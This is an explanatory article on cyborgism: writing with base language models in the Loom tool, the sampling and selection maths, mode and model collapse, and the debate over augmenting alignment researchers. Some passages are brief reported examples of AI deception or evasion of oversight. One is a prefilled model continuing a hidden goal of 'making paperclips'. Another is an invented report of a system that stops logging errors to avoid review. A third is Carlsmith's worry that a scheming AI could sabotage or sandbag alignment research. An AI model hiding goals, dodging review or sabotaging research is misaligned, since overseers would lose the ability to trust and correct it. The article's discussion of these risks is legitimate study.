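# Cyborgism, and what happens when a language model is fed its own output

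## How a model's output comes back to it

Cyborgism is a way of writing and thinking with a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. The model proposes several continuations, a person picks one and edits it, and the model continues from the edited text, often for pages. In February 2023, Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous Janus proposed the practice in *Cyborgism* as a way to speed up AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They wanted to do this without building autonomous agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with little human help. They credit Connor Leahy, of the AI safety company Conjecture, with the word.

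After a few rounds, most of the text the model continues is its own output. The same thing happens in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot, because the chatbot's earlier replies stay in the transcript. It also happens, much more slowly, when developers train new models on text from a web partly generated by older models. How the returning text affects what comes next depends on how a language model generates text.

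### One token at a time

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The preceding text is the model's *context*, and its output is a *distribution*, which gives a probability to each possible next word. Strictly, the units are *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Most English words are a single token, but the 12 German words in the title of one of Einstein's papers make 27 tokens.

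The textbook's running example starts from the words "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program then picks one word at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called *sampling*. If it picks "all", it adds that word to the end of the context and runs the model again on "So long and thanks for all". This time "the" has a probability of 0.77, "your" 0.17, "our" 0.04 and "of" 0.02. If the program picks "the", the third run starts from "So long and thanks for all the", and a reader who knows Douglas Adams's novel would expect "fish" next. That context now contains five words written by a person and two generated by the model.

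If the first pick had been "your", which happens about one time in seven, the fish would have been ruled out. The second run would have started from "So long and thanks for your", where "help" is a sensible guess. Ordinary sampling never goes back to change a pick, so each random pick stays in the input for all the later ones.

The chain rule of probability puts this in general form. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ,

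p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

where the vertical bar means "given". In the example, the probability that the model continues with "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The rule itself is an identity and assumes nothing about language. The model's contribution is its estimate of each factor, and these estimates together fix a probability for every possible continuation, however long. "The model's distribution" usually means this whole set of probabilities. Every factor after the first has the earlier tokens to the right of the bar, and nothing in the formula marks whether a person or the model supplied them.

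The program that does the sampling can also reshape the distribution before it picks. The network's raw output is a score s(w) for each token w, and the usual conversion into probabilities contains an adjustable number T, the *temperature*:

p(w) = exp(s(w) / T) / Σ exp(s(v) / T)

with the sum running over all tokens v. At T = 1 the formula returns the distribution that the model learned. A lower temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a higher one evens them out. If the four words above were the only candidates, a temperature of 0.5 would raise "all" from 44% to 58% and cut "that" from 8% to 2%. A temperature of 2 would bring them to 35% and 15%.

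As the temperature approaches zero, the program almost always takes the most likely token, which is called *greedy decoding*. *Large Language Models*, a set of University of Washington lecture slides, compares greedy decoding with two kinds of sampling on the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding continues with "the capital of France", and sampling from the full distribution continues with "accordion Tuesday gravel". Nucleus sampling, which discards the unlikely tail and samples only from the tokens that make up, say, the top 90% of the probability, gives "known for its stunning architecture". The accordion example exaggerates what a good model does at temperature 1, but unlikely tokens are a real problem. If the odd tokens in the tail add up to only 1% of the probability at each step, a passage of 100 tokens still has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and the model then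 continues from it.

### Base models and post-training

A model's estimates come from its *weights*, the adjustable numbers in the network. Researchers also call them parameters, a slightly broader term. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on over 15 trillion tokens. In this first phase of training, called *pretraining*, a program has the model predict each token of an existing text from the tokens before it, then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) uses the term *base model* for a model that has only been through pretraining. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. For example, to continue a worked solution that begins "What is 347 × 28?", a model needs some procedure for multiplying.

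Jurafsky and Martin illustrate prediction with a guessing game named after the mathematician Claude Shannon. One player guesses the words of a hidden passage in order, and the other reveals the right word after each wrong guess, so the next guess always starts from the correct text. Pretraining works the same way. During generation, nothing corrects a bad guess, so it becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next word.

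*Post-training* is the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. A base model can already act roughly like an assistant if it is given the right context. Marks and colleagues mention a prompt made of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant", which the model then continues. To get more dependable behavior, developers take dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they prefer. In instruction tuning, they train the model on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. In reinforcement learning, they score replies that the model generates and make the good ones more probable. The resulting model still generates text by sampling one token at a time, but from a different distribution.

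### The simulator view

Janus gave one influential interpretation of what a base model is in the essay *Simulators*, which the blog Astral Codex Ten dates to September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Janus argued that a base model is a *simulator*, a system that can play out many possible texts and characters but has no goal of its own, even when its characters do. This distinguishes it from the kinds of AI that earlier writers on AI safety had described, such as agents with a built-in goal, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. In Kees and Janus's description, which matches the sampling loop, the model predicts how the state of a system will evolve, and sampling from the prediction updates the state. A base model given a question may answer it or add nine more questions, as in an exam, because real documents continue in both ways.

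The program runs as a sampling loop, but the chain rule does not establish that the network inside the loop has no goals. Marks and colleagues defend a related view of assistants, in which post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate. In one of their examples, someone started the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", a stock example from writing about dangerous AI. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged that goal, and think it more likely that the model filled in a familiar character. They also describe a rival view, the "masked shoggoth" (named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction), in which the network has its own agency and only plays the Assistant. They are unsure how complete their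 own account is.

People who broadly share the simulator view also disagree about post-training. Marks and colleagues think the view still basically holds afterwards. Kees and Janus think post-training gradually turns a simulator into something more goal-directed, which is a large part of why they prefer to work with base models. On either account, sampling works the same way, and a model's output returns to it in the same ways.

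### Three routes back

A model's output comes back to it most quickly through the context. The program appends each sampled token, and the next prediction depends on it. Kees and Janus describe a mistake in answering a question as evidence that more mistakes will follow, since documents that contain one error tend to contain others. The effect can build up over a long text, and some texts generated without human intervention drift towards an attractor, a topic or phrase to which generated text keeps returning. None of this changes the weights. Jurafsky and Martin explain that a prompt changes only the context and the network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes while processing the text. Once the context is emptied, the model is the same as before. If a chat product saves notes about a user and inserts them into the next conversation, the output takes longer to come back, but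 it still does so through the context.

Output can also come back through a person. Because sampling is random, running a model several times on the same text gives different continuations. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, keep these as branches of a tree that a writer can move around in, as does the cyborgist writing tool Loom. When the writer keeps one branch and drops the others, the text that returns to the model is no longer a fair sample of what the model would have written. It reflects what the writer liked, noticed, or had the patience to read. The model also influences the writer. Reynolds and McDonell want the model's output to inspire the writer's imagination and the writer's imagination to feed the model, and they tried this with five users of GPT-3, a base model that OpenAI released in 2020. The model's weights again stay the same, but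 what the writer picks up from the model can last for years, and the writer can bring it into a new context long after the old one is gone.

Only the route through training data changes weights, and it changes those of a later model. Someone publishes generated text, a developer collects it along with other web text, and the next model learns to predict it. This usually takes months or years. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes an early case. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, often repeated a sentence over and over. People posted and discussed samples of this, and some of those discussions ended up in GPT-3's training text. When GPT-3 fell into a loop, it would sometimes break off and output a statement that the passage was an example of text from a transformer language model (the transformer is the type of network both models use). In a forum comment, Janus argued that every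 published sample and public discussion of such habits makes future models more likely to recognise their own kind of text. The case is an anecdote and doesn't establish how often this happened, but it does show that a quirk of one model can shape the behaviour of the next without anyone planning it.

Developers also use this route on purpose when they have models write *synthetic data*, text generated specifically for training. Reinforcement learning does the same thing faster. The program samples replies from a model, scores them and immediately adjusts the weights, so the "later model" is the same network a moment afterwards. Kees and Janus suggest that developers could fine-tune models on records of people working with them, perhaps making one personal model for each user. The person's selections would then change the weights, and a preference that had lasted for one session would become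 part of the starting point for every later one.

### Mode collapse and model collapse

Two names in this field differ by a single letter and refer to different failures.

*Mode collapse* happens to a single model. The mode of a distribution is its most probable value, and a model with mode collapse puts nearly all its probability on a few outputs where many would be reasonable. A user who asks it for a short story twenty times may get the same plot with small changes. The usual cause is post-training. Kees and Janus describe the effect without naming it: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, they write, often narrow what one can get out of a model. A low temperature also makes outputs similar, but a user with access to the temperature setting can reverse that by raising it. Mode collapse is in the weights, so a higher temperature may bring back only part of the variety,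 along with more nonsense.

*Model collapse* happens over a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. Rare cases go missing first, and quality declines later. Suppose that a model writes 20 continuations of the textbook example, "So long and thanks for", and that a second model learns its probabilities by counting them. The word "that", with a probability of 0.08, has a 19% chance of not appearing. If it does not appear, the second model gives it a probability of zero, and neither that model nor any trained purely on its output will ever produce it. For "all", with a probability of 0.44, the chance of not appearing is about one in 100,000. Real networks do not learn by counting and seldom give any token a probability of exactly zero, so the loss is more gradual. Model collapse can happen even if no model in the series has mode collapse, because each model could reproduce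 its own training data quite faithfully and sampling would still lose a few rare cases each time.

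## Working by branching and selecting

Janus built Loom, a program for writing with a base model. It saves every continuation the model generates, so a writer can compare several, follow one and return to the others later. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus present it as the prototypical tool for the practice. Janus published the code on GitHub under the name socketteer. The software index Ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 12 February 2021.

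### A session in Loom

Suppose a writer uses an invented accident report to think about how an automated system might hide its own mistakes. She types an opening into Loom: "Incident report, 14 March. At 02:10 the night operator noticed that the sorting system had stopped logging errors." She presses a key, and the program samples five continuations of about a paragraph each. In the first, the cause is a loose cable. In the second, the operator phones a supervisor, who doesn't believe him. The third is a table of dates instead of a report, and the fourth only rephrases the opening. In the fifth, the system has stopped logging errors because every logged error led to a shutdown.

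She keeps the fifth and changes "shutdown" to "review", because she is more interested in a system that avoids inspection than in one that avoids being shut down. She then generates five more continuations from the edited text. Three choices later, the report has become a thriller with a saboteur in the ventilation shaft. She has typed two sentences and one word so far, and she types nothing more to fix this: she goes back to the last paragraph she liked, generates again from there, and deletes the thriller.

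The instructions socketteer published with *loom* list a keyboard command for each of these steps. A writer can also save an edit as a new branch, which keeps the original wording, or split a passage in the middle and branch from there. Other commands merge passages, bookmark them, or move a whole branch.

### The tree and the token probabilities

Loom stores the session as a tree. Each node holds a stretch of text, and its children are continuations of that text. The program builds the context for the next continuation by joining the text of all the nodes on the path from the root to the current one. Read mode shows this path as an ordinary page of prose. A second mode shows the whole tree as a diagram with branches the writer can expand and collapse.

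Rejected text therefore never reaches the model again, whereas in a chat a bad reply stays in the transcript along with the user's complaint about it. When the writer of the accident report discards the thriller, the model's next prediction is the same as if the thriller had never been written.

A path can also grow longer than the model's context allows. GPT-3's context originally held at most 2,048 tokens, only a few pages, so Loom lets the writer attach a hidden "memory" to any node. This is a note that goes to the model but does not appear in the story. She might use it to keep the operator's name in the context, or the fact that nobody has yet told the supervisor.

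The program also has a heatmap that colours tokens by how strongly the model predicted them, which helps the writer find places where the text could easily have gone another way. She can click on a token and swap in one of the model's other candidates. In the textbook example "So long and thanks for", she could replace "all" (44%) with "your" (15%) and continue from there, instead of resampling until "your" came up. Reynolds and McDonell, who presented their version of the interface at a 2021 workshop, suggested letting the program branch adaptively, at points where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. They also warned that such an interface can encourage writers to work passively.

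The "block multiverse" view plots the model's probability distribution directly. The writer enters a prompt and presses "Propagate", and the program draws the likely next tokens as blocks, each sized in proportion to its probability. It then divides each block among the tokens that could follow. In the textbook example, "all" would take 44% of the plot, and "the" would take 77% of that block. After a few tokens most blocks are too thin to read, so the writer clicks on one, and the program enlarges it to fill the plot and rescales the probabilities inside it. This is the same as adding that token to the context. The writer can also type in a real continuation, and the program marks its path in black to show how much probability the model gave it. The view reaches only a short way ahead, because five candidates per token make 390,625 paths after eight tokens.

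### From AI Dungeon to Loom

In an appendix to *Cyborgism*, Janus describes how the method began. In the summer of 2020, the only public way to use GPT-3 was AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which the player types an action and the model narrates the result. Janus soon let the model write almost uninterrupted instead, making small edits and pressing the game's retry button. Each retry took about 15 seconds. The historical scenes Janus started quickly turned into science fiction or psychological horror, though the historical characters stayed surprisingly coherent. Janus attributes this coherence partly to selection, having retried, cut or edited any continuation that damaged a character.

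Janus also learned from the retries that the first continuation is usually far worse than the best of several, and that more than one is often worth following. AI Dungeon could not branch, so Janus saved the alternatives in linked Google documents. When the documents multiplied too fast, Janus pasted the alternatives into a diagramming program. The next solution was a web app that operated many copies of the game at once through automated browsers and displayed up to a dozen continuations of the same text side by side.

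Around the time Janus started using this app, the stories changed so much that Janus half suspected AI Dungeon had installed a stronger model, or one that learned from the sessions, but it had done neither. Characters had begun to work out that they were living in generated text. One broke off a fight scene to explain how reality is woven from many possible futures, and mentioned a "Loom of Time". Janus branched the story there and had another character ask about it. Further down one branch, the characters retrieved an operating manual for the device, which described its interface and the principles for using it. Janus then got direct access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's programming interface and built Loom. The front page of Loom's documentation still introduces it mostly with text that a model generated in a Loom session.

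Janus thinks selection produced the manual. The missing interface was already on Janus's mind, and a person who repeatedly picks the most interesting of a dozen continuations will keep picking ones that touch on what they are already thinking about. The number of options had changed while the model stayed the same, which supports this explanation. But the account is one person's recollection from more than two years later, and Janus doesn't say how often characters in unselected GPT-3 stories made the same discovery. The model may also have responded to signs in the text that a machine had written it, which would produce similar stories with less selection.

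By 2023 Janus had a settled routine, "manual iterative rejection sampling". Janus generates continuations until one is good enough, picks it, and chooses the next place to branch, usually no more than a paragraph further on. The number of continuations ranges from an average of under 5 in easy stretches to upwards of 100 in hard ones. Janus types little, often half a sentence or a single word, partly because the text may be in a style Janus would find hard to write by hand. The largest tree made this way has about 10,000 pages, and its longest path is about 300 pages, or 3% of the total.

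Selecting a branch removes bad prose and also settles what is true in the story, because anything the text has left open can differ from branch to branch. In the accident report, nothing in the opening determined why the logging had stopped. The writer decided that when she kept the fifth continuation.

### How far selection moves the distribution

Let p be the model's distribution over possible next paragraphs, and q the distribution of the paragraphs that the writer keeps. The usual measure of how far q has moved from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

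D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln(q(y) / p(y))

with the sum running over all possible paragraphs y. It is an average, taken over the kept paragraphs, of the logarithm of how much more probable the selection has made them. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A bit is easier to picture. If the writer rules out the worse half of everything the model could write and samples from the better half, each remaining paragraph becomes twice as probable, and the divergence is exactly one bit.

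Now suppose that the writer has a fixed ranking of all possible paragraphs and always keeps the highest-ranked of N samples. Give every paragraph a position u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's output that ranks below it. A single random paragraph is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of N falls below u only if all N samples do, which has probability uᴺ, so its density at u is N × uᴺ⁻¹. Putting this density into the definition gives

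D = ∫₀¹ N uᴺ⁻¹ ln(N uᴺ⁻¹) du = ln N − (N − 1)/N

For N = 5 this is 0.81 nats, or 1.17 bits. For N = 100 it is 3.6 nats, or 5.2 bits, so the writer reads twenty times as much text to get a shift about four and a half times as large.

Developers use the same procedure to improve a model's answers, with a program doing the ranking, and many machine learning papers quote this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Selection can at most eliminate one of them, so the divergence never exceeds one bit, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is accurate when the N samples are very unlikely to include repeats, as with a base model that writes whole paragraphs. Mroueh proved the same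 bound a different way in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

A single choice among five has a weak influence. The paragraph the writer keeps beats a fresh unselected one, by her own ranking, at most five times out of six. But by the chain rule, the divergences of successive choices add up. Over 300 choices at N = 5, the total can reach 300 × 1.17, or about 350 bits. At that total, a typical finished text is around 2³⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁵, times as probable under her choices as it would be from the model alone.

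How often she chooses matters much more than how much she reads. If she picks each 100-word paragraph from five candidates, 300 choices produce a 30,000-word text and require reading 150,000 words. Choosing the best of five complete drafts would require the same amount of reading, but would move the distribution by 1.17 bits in total. Choosing at every paragraph has up to 300 times the effect because she can keep a good paragraph without keeping the bad ones from the same draft, and because every later paragraph continues from the one she kept.

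For example, suppose 10% of the model's paragraphs have some feature, such as a remark about who reads the system's logs. In 300 unselected paragraphs, it would appear about 30 times. If a writer sees five options for each paragraph and always picks one with the feature when there is one, about 41% of the chosen paragraphs will have it, or 123 out of 300. This assumes that each paragraph is independent of the earlier ones. In a real session, the chosen remarks stay in the context, and a subject that has come up often is likely to come up again, so the true number would probably be higher.

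Even so, 350 bits is a small part of the information in the text. At roughly one bit per character, a common estimate for English prose, 30,000 words contain about 180,000 bits, so the writer's choices account for about 0.2% of them. The rest comes from the model and the random draws. This fits Janus's impression that much more came out of the system than went in. Janus also found that one could control anything in the story, but only so much of it at once. Similar arithmetic fits this too. If a writer wants three unrelated features in the same paragraph, and each occurs 20% of the time, she will need about 125 samples on average to get all three. If she looks for them one at a time over several paragraphs, five samples for each will usually be enough.

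### Where a person departs from the formula

Janus stops when a continuation is good enough, and best-of-N describes this badly because it fixes the number of samples in advance. Beirami and colleagues also analyse the procedure of sampling until something passes a threshold, which is closer to what Janus does. If a share w of the model's output passes, the writer needs 1/w samples on average and the divergence is ln(1/w). For the same average number of samples, the threshold moves the distribution further:

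| Average samples per choice | Shift, best of N | Beats an unselected sample, at most | Shift, threshold | Beats an unselected sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.17 bits | 83% | 2.32 bits | 90% |
| 20 | 2.95 bits | 95% | 4.32 bits | 98% |
| 100 | 5.22 bits | 99% | 6.64 bits | 99.5% |

With a threshold that one paragraph in five passes, 300 choices come to about 700 bits, twice the earlier figure, because the writer keeps generating through an unlucky run. Under best-of-N she would have to accept the best of a bad batch. Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-N gives more improvement for each bit of divergence, so developers who want to improve a model's answers while changing it as little as possible have a reason to prefer it. The cyborgist writer usually doesn't have this concern, because she wants to move away from what the model would have written.

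People are also inconsistent. A writer may prefer the gloomy paragraph in the morning and the funny one at noon, or pick the second option because she is tired of reading. Choosing among N samples can shift the distribution most when her ranking is fixed. The shift is smaller if her ranking changes, and there is none if she picks at random. The bits from successive choices also count towards a single aim only if her preferences stay the same.

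Typing works in the other direction. If she types a word to which the model gave a probability of one in a thousand, that word alone contributes about 10 bits, as much as eight or nine choices among five options. Changing "shutdown" to "review" may have steered the report more than choosing the paragraph did. The formula also leaves out the effect of going back. When she abandons the thriller three choices in, she rejects a run of paragraphs because of where it led, although she liked each of them well enough at the time.

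The count of bits also ignores how useful they are. The writer Gwern made a similar calculation for pictures in *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop*, an essay about why careless AI images are so dull, and put the total human contribution to one illustration from the image generator Midjourney at under 65 bits. The wording of the prompt supplied up to 20 of these, and five to ten rounds of choosing the best of four pictures supplied up to another 20. Gwern calls all the figures upper bounds, since many of the choices were predictable. Gwern also estimates that about 25 bits were wasted in the selection and repair stages, where much of the work was discarding pictures with obvious faults such as mangled hands. A Loom user who rejects a continuation because it has turned into a table of dates wastes effort in the same way.

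Gwern allows up to two bits for each choice among four pictures, while the best-of-N formula gives 0.92 bits. The figures differ because two bits are enough to record which picture won, but part of that information is only the good picture's position in the batch, which the formula leaves out.

### Why the method needs base models

Janus works almost exclusively with base models, and in 2023 named two from OpenAI, davinci and code-davinci-002. One reason is that base models produce more varied text. People can only select from what a model generates, and mode collapse makes a post-trained model's samples more alike. *Generative AI mode collapse*, another page on Gwern's website, mentions models that refuse to write poetry without rhyme. A poet who wants free verse can't get it from such a model by generating more samples.

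Suppose a post-trained model takes a story in the same direction 95% of the time. A batch of five will contain an alternative only 23% of the time, and the writer needs 14 samples for an even chance of seeing one. The samples may still differ in wording, so the best-of-N formula can give a sizable shift even when the writer is only choosing between phrasings of one idea. Beirami and colleagues saw an extreme case when they tested the formula on a post-trained version of Google's Gemma model. For questions like "What is the capital of France?", where the answers barely vary, the formula overstated the shift even at about 20 samples.

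The chat format of post-trained models is a separate difficulty. Janus inserts fragments into the model's text and has it continue from mid-sentence, with nothing marking who wrote what. A post-trained model is trained to reply to a user's message, so if the user sends half a sentence from an accident report, it may well offer advice on writing accident reports instead of continuing the sentence.

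Writers can still select from the output of post-trained models, but the variety has to come from something other than repeated sampling. *NarrativeLoom* (2026), an academic project, gets it from ten different personas, each of which proposes the next beat of a story. The interface lists the options that are consistent with the story first and keeps all ten available. The writer then selects one, edits it and has the system expand it into prose. The design follows a theory of creativity called blind variation and selective retention, which describes Loom equally well. However, NarrativeLoom's designers decided in advance which ten directions a story could take, whereas the variety in Loom comes from whatever the base model learned.

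### Later tools, and what is available in 2026

Several programmers have rebuilt Loom in more convenient forms. The most accessible is a plugin for the note-taking program Obsidian, which celeste released in 2023 as *Loom*. By February 2026 it had gone through 59 versions and been downloaded 6,302 times. That is a modest number for free software, so the practice probably still has a small following. Another program, *weave*, is meant to reproduce all of Loom's features and lets the writer switch between an OpenAI model and a local one partway through a story. *OpenLoom* is a proposed standard for how such programs represent nodes and trees. Tapestry Loom, a more recent interface, is meant for experienced users of base models.

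Pantheon, which Kees and Sofia Vanhanen released in July 2024, departs further from the original. The user types her thoughts one at a time, and several AI characters, called daemons, respond with comments and questions. She writes the main text and the model reacts to it, so she does far more than select. *Material for Thought* (2026) describes a program that is also called Loom but is unrelated to Janus's. Its user sets up characters with goals, watches a simulation of them, introduces new events, and selects which direction to keep developing.

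*textile*, a small browser program that looks like a Game Boy, follows the original more closely. It generates three branches from a fresh node, each a word, a sentence or a paragraph long. It also has an "auto-loom" mode, in which the model generates the branches, rates them and continues from the one it rates highest, for up to 25 rounds. With three branches per round and a consistent judge, 25 rounds could move the text by about 16 bits, all towards the model's preferences. Although this mode produces the same kind of tree on the screen, it isn't cyborgism by Kees and Janus's definition, which requires that only the human steers.

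Branching interfaces are therefore easy to find in 2026, but strong base models are harder to find. OpenAI has retired both of the models that Janus named, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer the public their flagship models only in post-trained form. textile gets its models through OpenRouter, which resells access to many companies' models, and those textile advertises include Claude, Gemini and GPT-4, all post-trained.

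A cyborgist who wants a base model now mostly relies on developers who publish their weights. socketteer's instructions for the original Loom explain how to run the base version of Meta's Llama 3 8B on the user's own computer. Its 8 billion parameters take up about 5 gigabytes when compressed, so an ordinary laptop can hold them. Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek have also published much larger base models, including Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. Llama 3.1 405B takes up over 200 gigabytes even when compressed, so most people would have to rent a server to use it. But nobody can retire a model that its users have already downloaded, so a writer with a large tree can keep extending it with the same model for years.

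## The case for augmenting alignment researchers, and its record

Kees and Janus wanted alignment researchers to learn this way of working because they thought time was short. In *Cyborgism*, they predicted that powerful autonomous agents will eventually take control of the long-term future from humanity unless people coordinate to prevent it. They wanted to get as much useful thinking as possible out of language models before that happened, without making it happen sooner.

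### The argument in 2023

The argument starts from four weaknesses of base models. A base model doesn't pursue goals, and a small change to the prompt can completely change the text it produces. It loses coherence over long documents. It has little access to information about the present, so it can't determine today's date unless the prompt includes it. It is also unreliable, because each odd sample can move the text further from the training data.

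A company that wants to sell an AI assistant has to fix all four weaknesses. Kees and Janus pointed out that fixing them also builds an agent. A system that pursues a goal, follows a plan for weeks, tracks its situation and rarely makes mistakes has most of what it needs to act alone. They thought building a good oracle would have the same effect, because it must break questions into parts, reason through many steps and keep its facts current. They therefore regarded work on these weaknesses as dangerous even when its purpose was to help alignment researchers.

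"Cyborgism" proposed that a person supply what the model lacks. The writer of the accident report in the last section did this when she kept the report's purpose in mind and threw away the thriller. With a person in this role, the model's weaknesses become useful. Because the model has no goals, it will follow any line of thought the person chooses. A researcher who has been stuck on a problem for a month can't forget her earlier attempts, but she can get a fresh start by giving the model an empty context. The model will also reason from an assumption that everyone knows to be false.

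An unreliable model can be more useful than a careful one to a researcher who picks from many outputs, because she cares about the best one. A company with millions of users has to worry about the worst. Suppose that 3% of the unreliable model's ideas are good and the rest are nonsense, while the careful model is always sensible but has a good idea only 1% of the time. In 20 samples, the unreliable model produces at least one good idea 46% of the time and the careful one 18%. This only helps if the researcher can recognise a good idea.

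One commenter on the essay thought the authors were too relaxed about the faults that companies train out of their models. The commenter argued that if a model writes that men are doctors and women are nurses when no character in the text calls for it, the model has a false picture of the world, and a researcher should hesitate to think with it.

### The rival plan

OpenAI had recently published a plan to automate alignment research, which Kees and Janus quote. Its models would take over more and more of the work and eventually "conceive, implement, study, and develop better alignment techniques than we have now", while people mostly provided oversight. Kees and Janus expected such assistants to be useful only for narrow tasks until someone fixed the four weaknesses. By then a dangerous agent would be close, so researchers would have very little time to use the assistants, whereas they could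 start practicing cyborgism immediately with GPT-3.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a fuller case for automation in a 2025 essay. He argued that human researchers are slow and scarce, and that they will probably run out of time if AI speeds up capabilities research while safety work still depends on them. He wanted developers to aim first for an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and to use it to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. He argued that building that AI should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence directly.

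Carlsmith also expects any AI that could take control from humanity to be capable of expert alignment research, so somebody would probably have access to such an AI for at least a while before a disaster. This partly answers Kees and Janus but leaves open how long that period would last, and Carlsmith accepts that a scheming AI might sabotage the research or hold back its best work. He also supports enhancing human researchers, for example by emulating whole brains on computers, but worries that this would take too long. Cyborgism is a much milder enhancement that requires only a laptop.

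### How it could fail

Kees and Janus named three ways their plan could fail, the simplest being that it might not work. They admitted that most of the evidence was anecdotal, and that speeding up present research somewhat would achieve only so much. They hoped for kinds of thinking that people can't do alone. For example, a model might translate an argument between two researchers with different backgrounds, or notice that a problem resembles one in a distant field.

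The plan could also improve AI capabilities directly, because making a tool more useful often means letting it pursue goals. Kees and Janus give the example of a missile. An engineer can refine its shape and aiming system, but its accuracy is limited because nobody can predict the wind exactly. An onboard computer that steers towards the target removes that limit and gives the missile a little agency. A cyborgist faces the same temptation, because the session records that Kees and Janus suggested using for fine-tuning could also train a model to make the cyborgist's choices itself.

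"Cyborgism" worries most that capabilities researchers would use the same tools. It suggests avoiding public demonstrations, keeping code private and, if necessary, abandoning the project. It also acknowledges that these barriers would work worst for the most effective tools, because everybody wants those. So far the practice has probably stayed too small to speed up capabilities research much, and for the same reason it can't have done much for alignment.

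### The limit set by the human step

Two commenters objected that the person would hold everything back. They used Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about programs in which only some parts can run faster. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Even if the model works instantly, the speedup S can't exceed 1 / (1 − p), where p is the share of the work delegated to it. Delegating half of the work makes research at most twice as fast, and delegating 90% at most ten times as fast. One commenter doubted that cyborgism would speed up research by even 50%. By the formula, a 50% speedup requires delegating at least a third of the work, even if the model does it instantly.

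Suppose a researcher spends 40 hours on an essay, 10 of them drafting and 30 thinking and checking. If a model drafts instantly, she finishes in 30 hours, or 1.33 times as fast. But a Loom user also has to read the continuations she rejects. If this takes five hours, she is only 1.14 times as fast. Running more copies of the model won't help her much, because each new set of continuations starts from the text she has just chosen.

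One reply conceded that autonomous agents will eventually overtake human-steered research, but held that nobody knows how long better tools can delay this. Another commenter observed that Amdahl's law also limits damage, since a person with bad aims and a passive model can't improve explosively while every step waits for the person. The essay suggests a third answer, which is that the law compares two speeds at the same task, so it doesn't apply if choosing among a model's outputs leads a researcher to an idea she would never have had. This answer depends on evidence that such ideas turn up.

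The law also applies to automated research if people must approve each step. Carlsmith suggests that the AI could keep working while people review what it has done and intervene only when they find a problem. The AI then doesn't have to wait for approval, but it may build much more work on a flawed result before anyone notices.

### How long a team might stay ahead

Even a slow team of people and AI may be the best option for a time. Kulveit and Hadshar's *Cyborg Periods* (2023), published later the same month, divides the history of each field into three periods. In a human period, people clearly outperform AI. In a cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so a team of both beats either alone. In an AI period, people add nothing to the AI's results or make them worse. In 2023, the paper placed alignment research in the human period, programming and visual art in the cyborg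 period, and chess and go in the AI period.

Kulveit and Hadshar thought that cyborg periods might be short but decisive. Teams would have more power than people had before, would know more about what advanced AI looks like, and could still change course. The order of the periods also matters, because existential risk should be lower if AI speeds up alignment research before it speeds up AI research in general.

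In an argument over the chess example, one commenter reasoned that a person with a chess engine can't be weaker than the engine alone, because the person can always play the engine's move. That is true if the player knows when to defer, but overriding the engine at the wrong moments makes the team weaker.

Another comment on the post proposes a more practical test, based on how best to split a $1,000 budget between people and AI. In a cyborg period, the best split includes both, and still would if the price of either changed tenfold. In an AI period, moving any money from AI to people makes the result worse.

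### What Janus and the "borgs" report

Janus wrote that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, partly because the model was too weak and partly because the research is hard. Janus had also used it intensively for only about six months, for tasks such as drafting forum posts from outlines, criticising ideas in conversation with simulated researchers, and generating comment sections for drafts. Janus mentions a running joke that whenever a collaborator suggested an idea, GPT had already suggested it days or months before. The model may have had good ideas, but the joke leaves out the suggestions that nobody remembered.

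Janus claimed larger gains in understanding language models. In 2020 Janus wrote about chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, and says the technique took two more years to become widely recognised. The simulator view and early observations of mode collapse came out of the same months of use. These gains helped anyone studying language models, but they don't show that branching and selecting produces better alignment research. Janus adds that other heavy users of GPT-3 also knew about chain-of-thought early, which suggests that long exposure mattered more than any particular tool.

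Janus has since worked with Anima Labs, a nonprofit research institute close to a loose community of independent researchers known as the "borgs". They pay less attention to benchmarks than to what models write about themselves, which they take seriously as evidence. Antra, a member of Anima Labs, argues that a model learns to represent both itself as a predictor and the character it is playing, using the same internal circuits for both. If so, the character's statements about itself could contain information about the network.

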